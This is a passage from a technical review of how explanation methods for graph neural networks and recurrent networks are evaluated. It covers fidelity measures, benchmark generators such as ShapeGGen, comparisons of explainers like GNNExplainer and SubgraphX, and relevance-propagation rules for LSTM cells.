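Faber and colleagues proposed new tasks that a network can solve in few ways other than the intended one. In the infection task, which is similar to the one He and colleagues used, the network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. If there is only one shortest path to an infected node, that path is the expected explanation. It is not quite everything the network used, since the network must also have used information from elsewhere in the graph to rule out a closer infected node. But deleting the other edges would not change the answer, while deleting any edge on the path would.

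In the community task, a model predicts which group a node belongs to in a graph made up of densely linked groups. The evidence is the links inside that group, so an explanation that extends into another group is wrong.

The third task tests negative evidence and saturation. The network compares the numbers of red and blue neighbours, as in the earlier GNNExplainer example, and a complete explanation of "more red" gives the blue ones a negative sign. Saturation occurs when the evidence is overwhelming. With ten red neighbours and no blue ones, the probability of "more red" is 0.99995. Its gradient with respect to any one edge is about 0.00005, and deleting one edge lowers it by about 0.00008. Gradients and occlusion would both assign the neighbours almost no importance. This problem disappears if the method explains the score before the sigmoid, where each red neighbour adds exactly 1.

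The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* runs each experiment ten times by default. It uses four layers for the infection and community tasks and one layer for negative evidence, presumably so that only direct neighbours can matter. Faber and colleagues applied the tasks to gradient-based methods, occlusion, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. Tests of this design can reveal faults that planted-motif tests cannot. For example, GNNExplainer treats opposing and irrelevant neighbours alike, which a planted-motif score could not have revealed because the expected explanations in those tests contain no negative evidence.

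### Generating graphs without the faults

Faber and colleagues' tasks are few and narrow. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) responded in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* with ShapeGGen, a generator of benchmark graphs. The user can vary the graph size, the number of neighbours, the motif size, whether linked nodes tend to share a label, and how many node features carry information about the label. Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant explanations, weak networks and answers that a trivial baseline could find.

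They also changed the scoring. If $M$ is the set of edges or nodes that an explainer returns and $\zeta$ is the collection of all valid explanations, the accuracy is the best overlap with any of them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{T \in \zeta}\ \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|}$$

Suppose a molecule contains two chemical groups of equal size, either of which would justify the label "mutagenic". An explainer that returns exactly one of them scores 1, whereas it would score ½ if compared with both groups together. This scoring handles redundancy in the data as long as the benchmark lists every valid reason.

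ShapeGGen lets researchers change one property of the graphs at a time. Agarwal and colleagues used it to test eight explainers for unfaithfulness, a measure from 0 to 1 that compares the network's output on the full input with its output on the explanation. Unfaithfulness averaged 0.75 with houses as motifs and was about 60% lower on average with triangles. They conclude that existing explainers fail on large explanations. Part of the effect could come from their setup, because they always kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. In a neighbourhood of 20 edges, that is five edges, which is enough for a triangle but one too few for a house.

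A better data generator narrows the gap between what determines the label and what the network uses, but it can't close it, because a network can fit even clean data in an unexpected way. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a trained GNN may rely on "an entirely different rationale". *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, makes much the same complaint about planted subgraphs. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) also started from the absence of reliable ground truth. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, they set out to judge edge scores against the model instead.

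### Deleting the explanation, or everything else

Fidelity measures need no planted pattern, so they work on real data. They delete part of the graph and run the network again. Let $S_i$ be the explanation for graph $G_i$, and $P(y_i \mid G_i)$ the probability of the class being explained. Over $N$ graphs,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid G_i \setminus S_i)\big]$$

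$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid S_i)\big]$$

Fidelity-plus ($\mathrm{Fid}_+$) is the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed from the graph. It tests whether the explanation is necessary, and higher is better. Fidelity-minus ($\mathrm{Fid}_-$) tests whether the explanation is sufficient by measuring the drop when only the explanation is kept, so lower is better. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also combines them in the characterization score, the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$.

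The node in the earlier example has three red, one blue and two grey neighbours, and its probability of "more red" is 0.88. Deleting the red edges lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Keeping only the red edges raises the probability to 0.95.

| Explanation | Fidelity-plus | Fidelity-minus | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| three red edges | 0.61 | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| three red edges and the blue one | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
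| all six edges | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The network used exactly the four coloured edges, but the explanation that leaves out the blue one scores better in every column. Fidelity defined this way rewards including evidence for the class and penalises including evidence against it. Some researchers take the absolute difference instead, which makes the second column 0.07, 0 and 0 and puts the red edges last on sufficiency. Adding the two grey edges doesn't worsen any of the scores. As *BAGEL* notes, the full input is always a faithful explanation, so a fidelity score means little unless it is reported with the size of the explanation.

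There is some evidence that deletion tests and planted motifs agree. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022), Tan and colleagues introduced the counterfactual method CF² and scored explainers by how often the prediction changed when the explanation was removed and how often it stayed the same when only the explanation was kept. They report that these scores correlated strongly with accuracy against the expected explanations on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, and they argue that this justifies trusting the scores where no ground truth exists. Three datasets are limited support for such a general conclusion, and two of them are open to the objections above.

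### Is the evidence gone, or is the graph just strange?

A cut graph may look nothing like the training data, so the earlier doubt about deleting pixels applies here too. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in which a nitro group is the accepted reason for calling a molecule mutagenic. The group has two bonds, so to compute fidelity-minus we have to run the network on a two-bond "molecule" that was not in its training data and could not exist.

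Suppose the network gives every tiny graph a probability of 0.5 because it has learned nothing about them. If a nitro group raised the full molecule's probability to 0.9, an explanation containing only that group gets a fidelity-minus of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is poor. Adding enough irrelevant bonds makes the explanation resemble the training graphs, so the probability returns to 0.9 and fidelity-minus drops to 0, a perfect score for a worse explanation.

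One approach is to fine-tune the network on graphs with edges removed before measuring the effect of the removal, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) does. But the fine-tuned network is no longer the one whose prediction needed explaining. Zheng and colleagues add that an outside evaluator often can't retrain the model.

Their own remedy, robust fidelity, deletes less. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. For one graph $G$ with explanation $S$, the two measures are

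$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

These are the original measures when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averaged over 50 runs. With these values, each run deletes about a tenth of either the explanation or the rest of the graph.

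To test this, they removed a fraction of the true motif's edges and added a fraction of the edges outside it. They then checked whether each measure got worse as the result moved further from the true motif. The ideal Spearman correlation between this distance and the measure is −1 for fidelity-plus and +1 for fidelity-minus. GCN stands for graph convolutional network, and GIN for graph isomorphism network, another common design.

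| Network and data | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The improvement is large where the original measures were close to useless, as for the GCN on Tree-Cycles. But the test is easier than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues held the fraction of edges from outside the motif fixed when they computed each correlation. They did this because, as they acknowledge, none of the measures can detect padding. The correlations therefore show only that robust fidelity falls as motif edges go missing.

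In the last row, every measure disagrees almost completely with the "gold standard". Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. Another possible explanation is that the network didn't use the planted grid, in which case the fidelity measures could be right and the "gold standard" wrong. A test that validates a measure against planted motifs can't distinguish between these explanations, so it has the problem Faber and colleagues described.

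I think robust fidelity only partly answers the out-of-distribution objection. A graph with a few edges missing is closer to the training data than a two-bond fragment, but a molecule with one bond missing may still be chemically impossible. The supporting theorem also assumes that a network's performance declines gradually as graphs become less typical, which isn't guaranteed for a real network. It assumes that at a distance of $d$ edges from typical graphs, the network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^\delta$, where $\delta$ is small.

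Small deletions also miss redundancy inside the explanation. In the nitro group example, if deleting both bonds lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, ordinary fidelity-plus is 0.6. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, a run deletes at least one bond 19% of the time and both bonds 1% of the time. If the network needs both bonds, robust fidelity-plus is 0.19 × 0.6 = 0.11. If either bond is enough, it is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, hardly different from the score of an irrelevant part, and the chance that 50 runs include any that delete both bonds is only about 40%. The user has to choose between small deletions, which keep the graph similar to the training graphs, and larger ones, which are more likely to reveal redundancy.

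### Measures that can't stand in for one another

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that all these measures are computed the same way. The evaluator chooses which changes to the graph are allowed and how to measure the change in output, then averages that measurement over the allowed changes. To test sufficiency, the evaluator changes only the parts of the graph outside the explanation, and to test necessity, only the explanation. Fidelity-minus allows one change, deleting everything outside the explanation. Robust fidelity-minus allows many partial deletions, and unfaithfulness sets the irrelevant features to zero but keeps the edges.

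They prove that, depending on the network and the graph, an explanation can score perfectly under one choice of changes to the graph and as badly as possible under another. Two measures may never run the network on the same altered graph, so a good result on one doesn't limit how bad the other can be. Suppose a node has three red neighbours and one grey one, and the explanation is the three red edges. Deleting the grey edge leaves the probability of "more red" at 0.95, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient. If the evaluator instead replaces the rest of the neighbourhood with that of another node, which has five blue neighbours, the score drops to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Both results are correct, because deletion tests whether the network needed the rest of this graph, while replacement tests whether the explanation would determine the prediction in any surroundings.

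In an experiment on synthetic graphs, Azzolin and colleagues compared three networks that each select a subgraph and predict from it. When the allowed changes included replacing the rest of the graph, the networks LECI, GSAT and CIGA had sufficiency scores of 81, 78 and 65. When only random deletions were allowed, the scores were 82, 84 and 73, so GSAT ranked above LECI. The gap between those two is about the size of the spread between training runs, so the change of order is weak evidence by itself. The proof is stronger evidence, although it shows what can happen, not how often.

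Their criticism of necessity measures is more damaging, because it applies to every network. In a line of nodes $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_n$, for example, only the edge from $u_2$ can affect a one-layer GNN's prediction of the label of $u_1$. Fidelity-plus deletes the whole explanation, so it gives the same score to that single edge and to the entire line. Robust fidelity-plus also scores them equally, because it deletes each edge independently, and the chance of deleting the edge from $u_2$ doesn't depend on how many other edges are in the explanation.

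Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If that number is one, a relevant edge is always deleted when it is the only edge in the explanation, but only a tenth of the time when nine irrelevant edges accompany it. The number must not depend on the individual graph. If an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the number is set to 10% of the graph's edges, a ten-edge graph loses one edge, which is the relevant one half the time, while a twenty-edge graph loses both. They therefore base the number on the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust fidelity-plus rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34. Even so, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) reports that most faithfulness measures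 can miss explanations that have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer.

A stricter standard would not help. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective GNNs, which never give two different neighbourhoods the same state. In such a network, changing any part of the graph that can affect a prediction shifts the output at least slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore all nodes within $L$ edges for a node prediction in an $L$-layer network, and the whole graph for a graph prediction, whatever the network has learned. A useful measure has to allow some change in the output, and somebody has to decide how much and under which alterations. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank explaining its loan decisions could choose the settings that make its explanations score well, and they argue that it should have to disclose those settings.

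## Which graph explanation methods do best when compared?

No graph explainer has come first in every large comparison. Simple gradient methods tend to do well when researchers delete edges and measure how the output changes, while SubgraphX often does well at recovering a planted pattern. GNNExplainer, the usual baseline, has ranged from clearly best to worse than random. The main comparisons up to 2024 used different networks and measures, and a 2026 comparison of about two million explanations supports only some of their results.

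### Real graphs and eBay transactions

*GraphFramEx* compared twelve methods for explaining predictions about nodes on ten public datasets, including citation networks and web pages. It cut every explanation to ten edges and computed a characterization score, which combines necessity and sufficiency. Saliency, which scores parts of the input by the size of the gradient, did best on this measure and was also the most efficient. Occlusion came second and beat saliency in one of four settings, but took about 10,000 times as long.

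Most of the methods found edges that were enough to preserve the prediction, but few found edges whose removal changed it. Only saliency, occlusion and "distance" exceeded 0.6 in any setting on fidelity-plus, which measures that change. Distance ranks edges by how close they are to the target node, without running the network. It probably does well because deleting the nearest edges cuts the node off from the rest of the graph.

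The ranking changed with the data. On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, saliency was among the least accurate methods. On an eBay graph of 289,000 nodes, where about 1.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, GNNExplainer was by far the best. *GraphFramEx* attributes this to GNNExplainer's separate masks for edges and node features, whereas the versions of saliency and integrated gradients in this test derived their edge scores from their feature scores. That conversion may be why the gradient methods did worse. The eBay test also covered only correct predictions. On five of the public datasets, every method scored lower when the network was wrong, and only saliency could still explain how the network reached its prediction, which is what someone looking for the cause of an error needs.

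### Planted patterns and molecules

Agarwal and colleagues ran their eight explainers on synthetic graphs and on molecules whose labels depend on known chemical groups. The table gives node explanation results for five of the explainers. Higher accuracy (overlap with the expected explanation) and lower unfaithfulness are better.

| Explainer | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: unfaithfulness | Benzene: accuracy | Benzene: unfaithfulness | Fluoride–carbonyl: accuracy | Fluoride–carbonyl: unfaithfulness |
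|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

SubgraphX was best on the synthetic graphs by both measures, and it stayed first when a graph convolutional network (GCN) replaced the graph isomorphism network (GIN). It was also the best at finding benzene rings, but it almost never found the fluoride and carbonyl groups. It returns connected subgraphs, which suit a ring better than two separate groups, but that can't be the whole reason, because it must usually have missed both groups. These molecules have about 21 atoms and the explanations keep a quarter of them,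 so a five-atom explanation that contained only the carbonyl group would still have an accuracy of about a third.

Integrated gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness on both sets of molecules, but their accuracy on benzene was below random. The network may have recognised benzene from something other than the complete ring, or the unfaithfulness score may be better for the wrong explanations. We can't tell which from this experiment.

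### Does the network's architecture matter?

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six synthetic datasets. They scored each explanation by how well it matched the planted pattern and by its fidelity, and excluded networks that had not reached about 95% accuracy in training. They then ranked the architectures by how well they could be explained on average:

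| | Whole graphs: match | Whole graphs: fidelity | Nodes: match | Nodes: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to explain | GCN | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
| Hardest to explain | GIN | GIN | Chebyshev network | Chebyshev network |

GIN was the hardest network to explain for whole graphs, but its explanations had the highest fidelity for nodes. This may be partly because fidelity for nodes measured only sufficiency, since deleting an explanation could also delete the target node. Longa and colleagues suggest that the GCN may seem easy to explain because researchers developed most explainers on it. Replacing the GCN's readout with an LSTM made the network harder to explain.

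For predictions about whole graphs, SubgraphX had the best average across architectures on both measures, but the best single combinations of method and architecture used edge gradients for matching the pattern and integrated gradients for fidelity. Scoring edges worked better than scoring nodes on these tasks, but worse for predictions about nodes.

Some of the low scores came from what the networks had learned. In one dataset, graphs of the first class contained either a grid or a house, and graphs of the second contained both. A network can solve this by predicting the second class when it detects both shapes and the first class otherwise. For the first class, explanations that matched the planted pattern had low fidelity, and those with high fidelity matched it poorly. In another dataset, the label depended on the number of star-shaped motifs. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained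 networks the stars without the surrounding graph, every network predicted the class with three or four stars, even if there was only one, so the stars alone were evidently not enough for these networks. The overall rankings partly hide such failures because they use only the class that each combination of network and explainer explained best.

### Two million explanations

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers without using planted patterns as the standard. They took five datasets, including citations, GitHub developers and films, and defined one task about nodes and one about edges for each. Some tasks were to predict a number, such as a film's average rating, a kind of task that earlier comparisons had mostly left out. They generated two million explanations, but 100 predictions per task, two networks and eight explainers give only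 16,000 distinct cases. Most of the explanations must therefore be repeats, which they needed to measure stability.

Their main measure, pertinence, is about the order in which an explainer ranks the parts of the input. They delete edges in that order until the prediction changes, which takes $K$ deletions, and compare the output at each step with the output under a random order:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{\text{explainer}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\big]$$

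$C(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions, and the final score is the average of $p$ over many random orders. For features, they replace values with those from a typical example of another class.

For example, take the earlier node with three red, one blue and two grey neighbours, where the score is the number of red neighbours minus the number of blue ones. The explainer's order deletes the red edges first, which lowers the score from 2 to 1, then 0, then −1, when the prediction changes. If the random order is red, grey, red, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. The explainer's order gives a strictly lower score at two of the three steps, so $p$ is 2/3.

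Even the best order has an average pertinence of only 0.75 in this example, because ties count as failures and half of all random orders also start with a red edge, which ties the first step. Ties also lower the scores of random explanations. After one deletion, the first of two random orders is strictly lower than the second only 31% of the time. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the random level but acknowledge that ties can push scores below it, so a score under 0.5 does not prove that an explainer is worse than random.

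The results for node classification were:

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edges deleted to change the prediction | Edge stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 | 1.00 |
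| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

Deconvolution, like guided backpropagation, suppresses negative signals during the backward pass. Gradient×input did almost as well as integrated gradients and took under 0.03 seconds per explanation, while integrated gradients took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, so Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient×input as the default. GNNExplainer performed close to random on edges but did well on features. The number of deletions separates the methods much less clearly, because its standard deviation was over 20 in every row.

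GNNExplainer uses the network's gradients to adjust its mask, and GraphMask reads the network's internal states. Nerini and colleagues inaccurately describe both methods as lacking access to the network's internals and relying on random perturbations, and attribute their low scores to this. GNNExplainer more likely scored low because its masks largely follow the sign of the gradient and ignore its size, so they are little help in deciding which of several helpful edges to delete first. GraphMask took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation and gave different results on each run, which suggests it was fitted to each prediction separately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had found it much less accurate when used that way.

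The sign of the gradient probably explains saliency's result too. In an unweighted graph every edge has weight 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't change it. But saliency usually takes the gradient's absolute value, so strong evidence against the prediction ranks as high as strong evidence for it. Deleting evidence against the prediction raises the output, which lowers pertinence.

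The comparison tested only GCNs and graph attention networks with two message-passing layers, and none of them made predictions about whole graphs. On the task of predicting links between GitHub developers, the networks were right only 60% to 62% of the time. Nerini and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should describe the network whether or not the network is accurate. Their code is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rerun the study. Nerini and colleagues advise users to measure pertinence again on their own data, with at least 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment.

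### The methods left out

Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that had an open-source licence, handled every type of task, and scored both edges and features. This excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, among others, so the result does not show that gradients beat them. SubgraphX had led in several of the earlier tests. PGExplainer has a more mixed record. It was the best choice in Longa and colleagues' study for graphs that contained both a grid and a house, but Agarwal and colleagues found that its node explanations for synthetic graphs were hardly more faithful than random ones. GNN-LRP's strongest results come from Schnake and colleagues, who developed it.

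Nerini and colleagues found that gradient methods are faithful, and they cite B-XAIC, a 2025 benchmark built from chemical data, among the studies that agree. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues, whose results support this finding on molecules but not on synthetic graphs, where SubgraphX was the most faithful.

### Repeating the explanation, or changing the graph

An explainer is unstable if it gives different explanations when run twice on the same input, or if its explanation changes when the graph changes slightly.

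GNNExplainer's explanations vary between runs on the same network. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran each explainer three times on the same network, with explanations fixed at ten edges. For GNNExplainer, the number of edges shared by two explanations, divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined, was around 0.5, which means they shared six or seven of their ten edges.

Nerini and colleagues also found that GNNExplainer varied between runs, but gave it a stability of 0.96 for edges, which sounds far better. The measure may partly explain the difference. They scale the two lists of edge weights to length 1, halve the distance between them, and subtract the result from 1. Even two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. At 0.96, corresponding weights typically differ by about 8% of their average size. If many edges have nearly equal weights, this is enough to change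 which ten rank highest. A user who sees only the top ten edges should therefore check how much they overlap between repeated runs.

Gradient methods involve no randomness, so they always give the same explanation for the same graph and have a stability of 1.00. They can still be unstable in the second way, giving a very different explanation for a nearly identical graph. Agarwal and colleagues made small changes to the graph that left the network's behaviour nearly the same, and measured the largest resulting change in the explanation by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The average was 0.81 for plain gradients, not much better than the 0.92 for random explanations, compared with 0.43 for GNNExplainer and 0.22 for PGExplainer.

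PGExplainer's low figure isn't necessarily a strength, since a method that always returned the same explanation would score 0 whatever the network did. PGExplainer's edge explanations also had an average distance of 1.00. According to *GraphFramEx*, Agarwal and coauthors had earlier derived theoretical upper bounds on instability. Such bounds don't show that a method's explanations are right.

Taking the largest change also matters for security. Someone who can alter a few edges or features might try to change the explanation while keeping the decision the same. An auditor who relies on the explanation needs to know about the worst case, which an average over random changes would miss. *GNNX-BENCH* tests random noise and deliberate attacks on the graph's structure separately. It also compares explanations across architectures, where a difference is not always a fault because two networks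 may reach the same prediction for different reasons.

### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when everything else stays the same. For edge explanations on synthetic graphs, Agarwal and colleagues found:

| Explainer | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| PGExplainer | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SubgraphX | 0.27 | 0.55 |

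SubgraphX ranks first for accuracy and last for faithfulness, and PGExplainer ranks the other way round. The two measures may disagree because the network didn't use the planted edges, or because keeping only a quarter of the edges produced graphs it couldn't handle.

Some measures barely distinguish the explainers. For feature explanations, unfaithfulness in the same study was between 0.015 and 0.017 for every method, including random selection. Pertinence differed much more between methods (0.94 for gradient×input and 0.52 for GraphMask), but it was measured on other data and networks.

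Results also depend on whether a task relies on node features or on graph structure. Nodes in the usual synthetic benchmarks have no informative features, so methods that start from feature gradients have little information to use. This is consistent with the results in *GraphFramEx*, where saliency did poorly on synthetic graphs and well on real ones. In the whole-graph tests by Longa and colleagues, a node-based method matched the planted pattern best on only one dataset, which was also the only one with meaningful node features. Agarwal and colleagues also report that explanations were 56% more faithful on average when linked nodes tended to be alike.

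### How much the success of gradients shows

Simple gradient methods have repeatedly done well since *GraphFramEx* reported good results for them in 2022, but the top method has changed. Saliency came first in that study. In the node classification results of Nerini and colleagues, it ranked only sixth of eight for edges, while integrated gradients and gradient×input led. The slope of the output has still often predicted the effect of deleting an edge, especially in shallow networks. New explainers should therefore have to beat gradient×input, which is fast and needs no training.

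The same success seems less likely on whole graphs, because He and colleagues found that gradients there usually changed sign as edge weights fell. Methods that score edges individually can also miss redundant evidence, as in the two-triangle network described earlier.

Pertinence would not reveal this weakness. The fastest way to change that network's prediction is to delete one edge from each triangle. The first deletion leaves the output at 1, which ties with every random order, so even an ideal explanation that ranks those edges first could not have a pertinence above 0.5, the supposed level of a random guess.

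## How can a prediction be passed back through the steps of a recurrent network?

Gradient methods have done well on graph networks, but most of those networks had only a few layers. A recurrent network that reads a fifty-word sentence is in effect fifty layers deep, and a gradient has to pass back through every step to reach the first word.

### Fading gradients and forgotten inputs

The earlier recurrent example halved its state at each step, so early inputs soon lost their influence. Their influence fades more slowly in a network that keeps nine tenths of its state, $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$. The first of 50 inputs reaches the final state with a weight of $0.9^{49}$, about 0.006, and its low score is correct because it barely affects that state.

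An input can also get a low score even though it decided the result. Suppose a network forgets nothing and passes each input through a tanh before storing it, $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tanh(x_t)$. It reads a 5 and then 48 small values, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. The small values cancel, so the final state of about 1 comes entirely from the 5. But tanh is almost flat at 5, so the gradient there is 0.0002, compared with 0.99 for each small value. In a map of the gradients, the 48 later steps would look important and the first would look irrelevant, just as if the network had forgotten it. Setting the first input to zero distinguishes the two cases, because this lowers the final state by 0.006 in the network that forgets (if that input was 1) and by 1 in the network that doesn't.

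Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this fading in LSTMs. They measured saliency, the absolute value of the gradient, which the chain rule turns into a product with one factor per step. They argue that the terms containing recurrent weights die out if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, which leaves

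$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

They conclude that the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much saliency survives. A gate that stays at 0.9 leaves a fraction of 0.006 after 49 steps, while one at 0.99 leaves 0.61. But the formula exaggerates the fading. Only the forget gate scales the memory as it passes directly from one step to the next. The other two factors apply once, when the network reads the memory out. With an output gate of 0.5 and a memory of 1, those two factors multiply to 0.21. Applying them at each of ten steps, as the formula does, would leave less than a millionth of the saliency even with a forget gate of 1.

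### Letting every step see all earlier inputs

To counter the fading, Ismail and colleagues changed the network. In input-cell attention, the LSTM cell at step $t$ receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far:

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big)$$

$X_t$ lists the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ holds weights that sum to 1. In the experiments, the rows of $M_t$ were averaged into a single vector. The gradient can then reach any input from the last step without passing through the steps between.

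They tested this on synthetic series with 100 steps and 100 features. Each series was random noise, with a block of features shifted up by 1 in one class and down by 1 in the other. The overlap in the table measures how closely the saliency map matches the absolute values of the input, so higher is better. Even a perfect map would score below 1, because the input also contains noise.

| Steps with the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Input-cell attention: accuracy | Input-cell attention: overlap |
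|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the block came early, the plain LSTM was barely better than chance. It had made almost no use of the block, so its saliency map correctly left the block out. When the block came in the middle, the LSTM was nearly always correct. Everything after step 70 was noise, so the LSTM must have retained information from the block, yet the map didn't highlight the block. The measure depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position, so gradients that were small everywhere may explain part of this failure.

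Brain scans gave clearer evidence. Volunteers performed a task in a scanner and then rested, and the network had to identify the task. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency ranking came from that period. Deleting the LSTM's top-ranked inputs lowered its accuracy by 2%. Deleting the inputs ranked highest for the network with input-cell attention lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM had relied on those inputs more than its own saliency map indicated.

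Input-cell attention replaces the LSTM with a different network, which may base its predictions on different evidence, so it doesn't explain an LSTM that is already in use. It can also be less accurate than other designs. When the position of the block varied from series to series, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 49.1% for the plain LSTM and 100% for an LSTM with attention over its hidden states.

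### Dividing credit between a gate and its signal

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can explain an existing LSTM, but it needs a rule for each kind of calculation in the cell. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave rules for weighted sums and for products. For a neuron $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ with $N$ inputs, input $i$ receives

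$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta b_j\big)}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\delta$ sets how much of the bias $b_j$ is shared among the inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 3 and −2 and has a bias of 1, so its value is 2, and all of that value must be distributed. Ignoring $\epsilon$, with $\delta = 0$ the inputs get 3 and −2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. With $\delta = 1$ the inputs get 3.5 and −1.5, which preserves the total of 2. Arras and colleagues preferred $\delta = 0$, which did slightly better in their word-deletion tests.

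When a gate multiplies a signal, their rule assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate already had its effect in the forward pass, by determining how much of the signal got through and so how much relevance there is to pass back.

Take a cell whose memory is 2, with a forget gate of 0.5, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 1:

```
old memory 2  x  forget gate 0.5  =  1.0 --\

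>--> new memory 1.8
candidate  1  x  input gate  0.8  =  0.8 --/
```

If the relevance of the new memory is 1.8, the rule for sums gives 1.0 to the upper product and 0.8 to the lower one. Other researchers proposed sharing each product in proportion to the two values, or equally. Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, set out these rules, which give:

| Rule | Old memory | Forget gate | Candidate | Input gate |
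|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the signal | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| In proportion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

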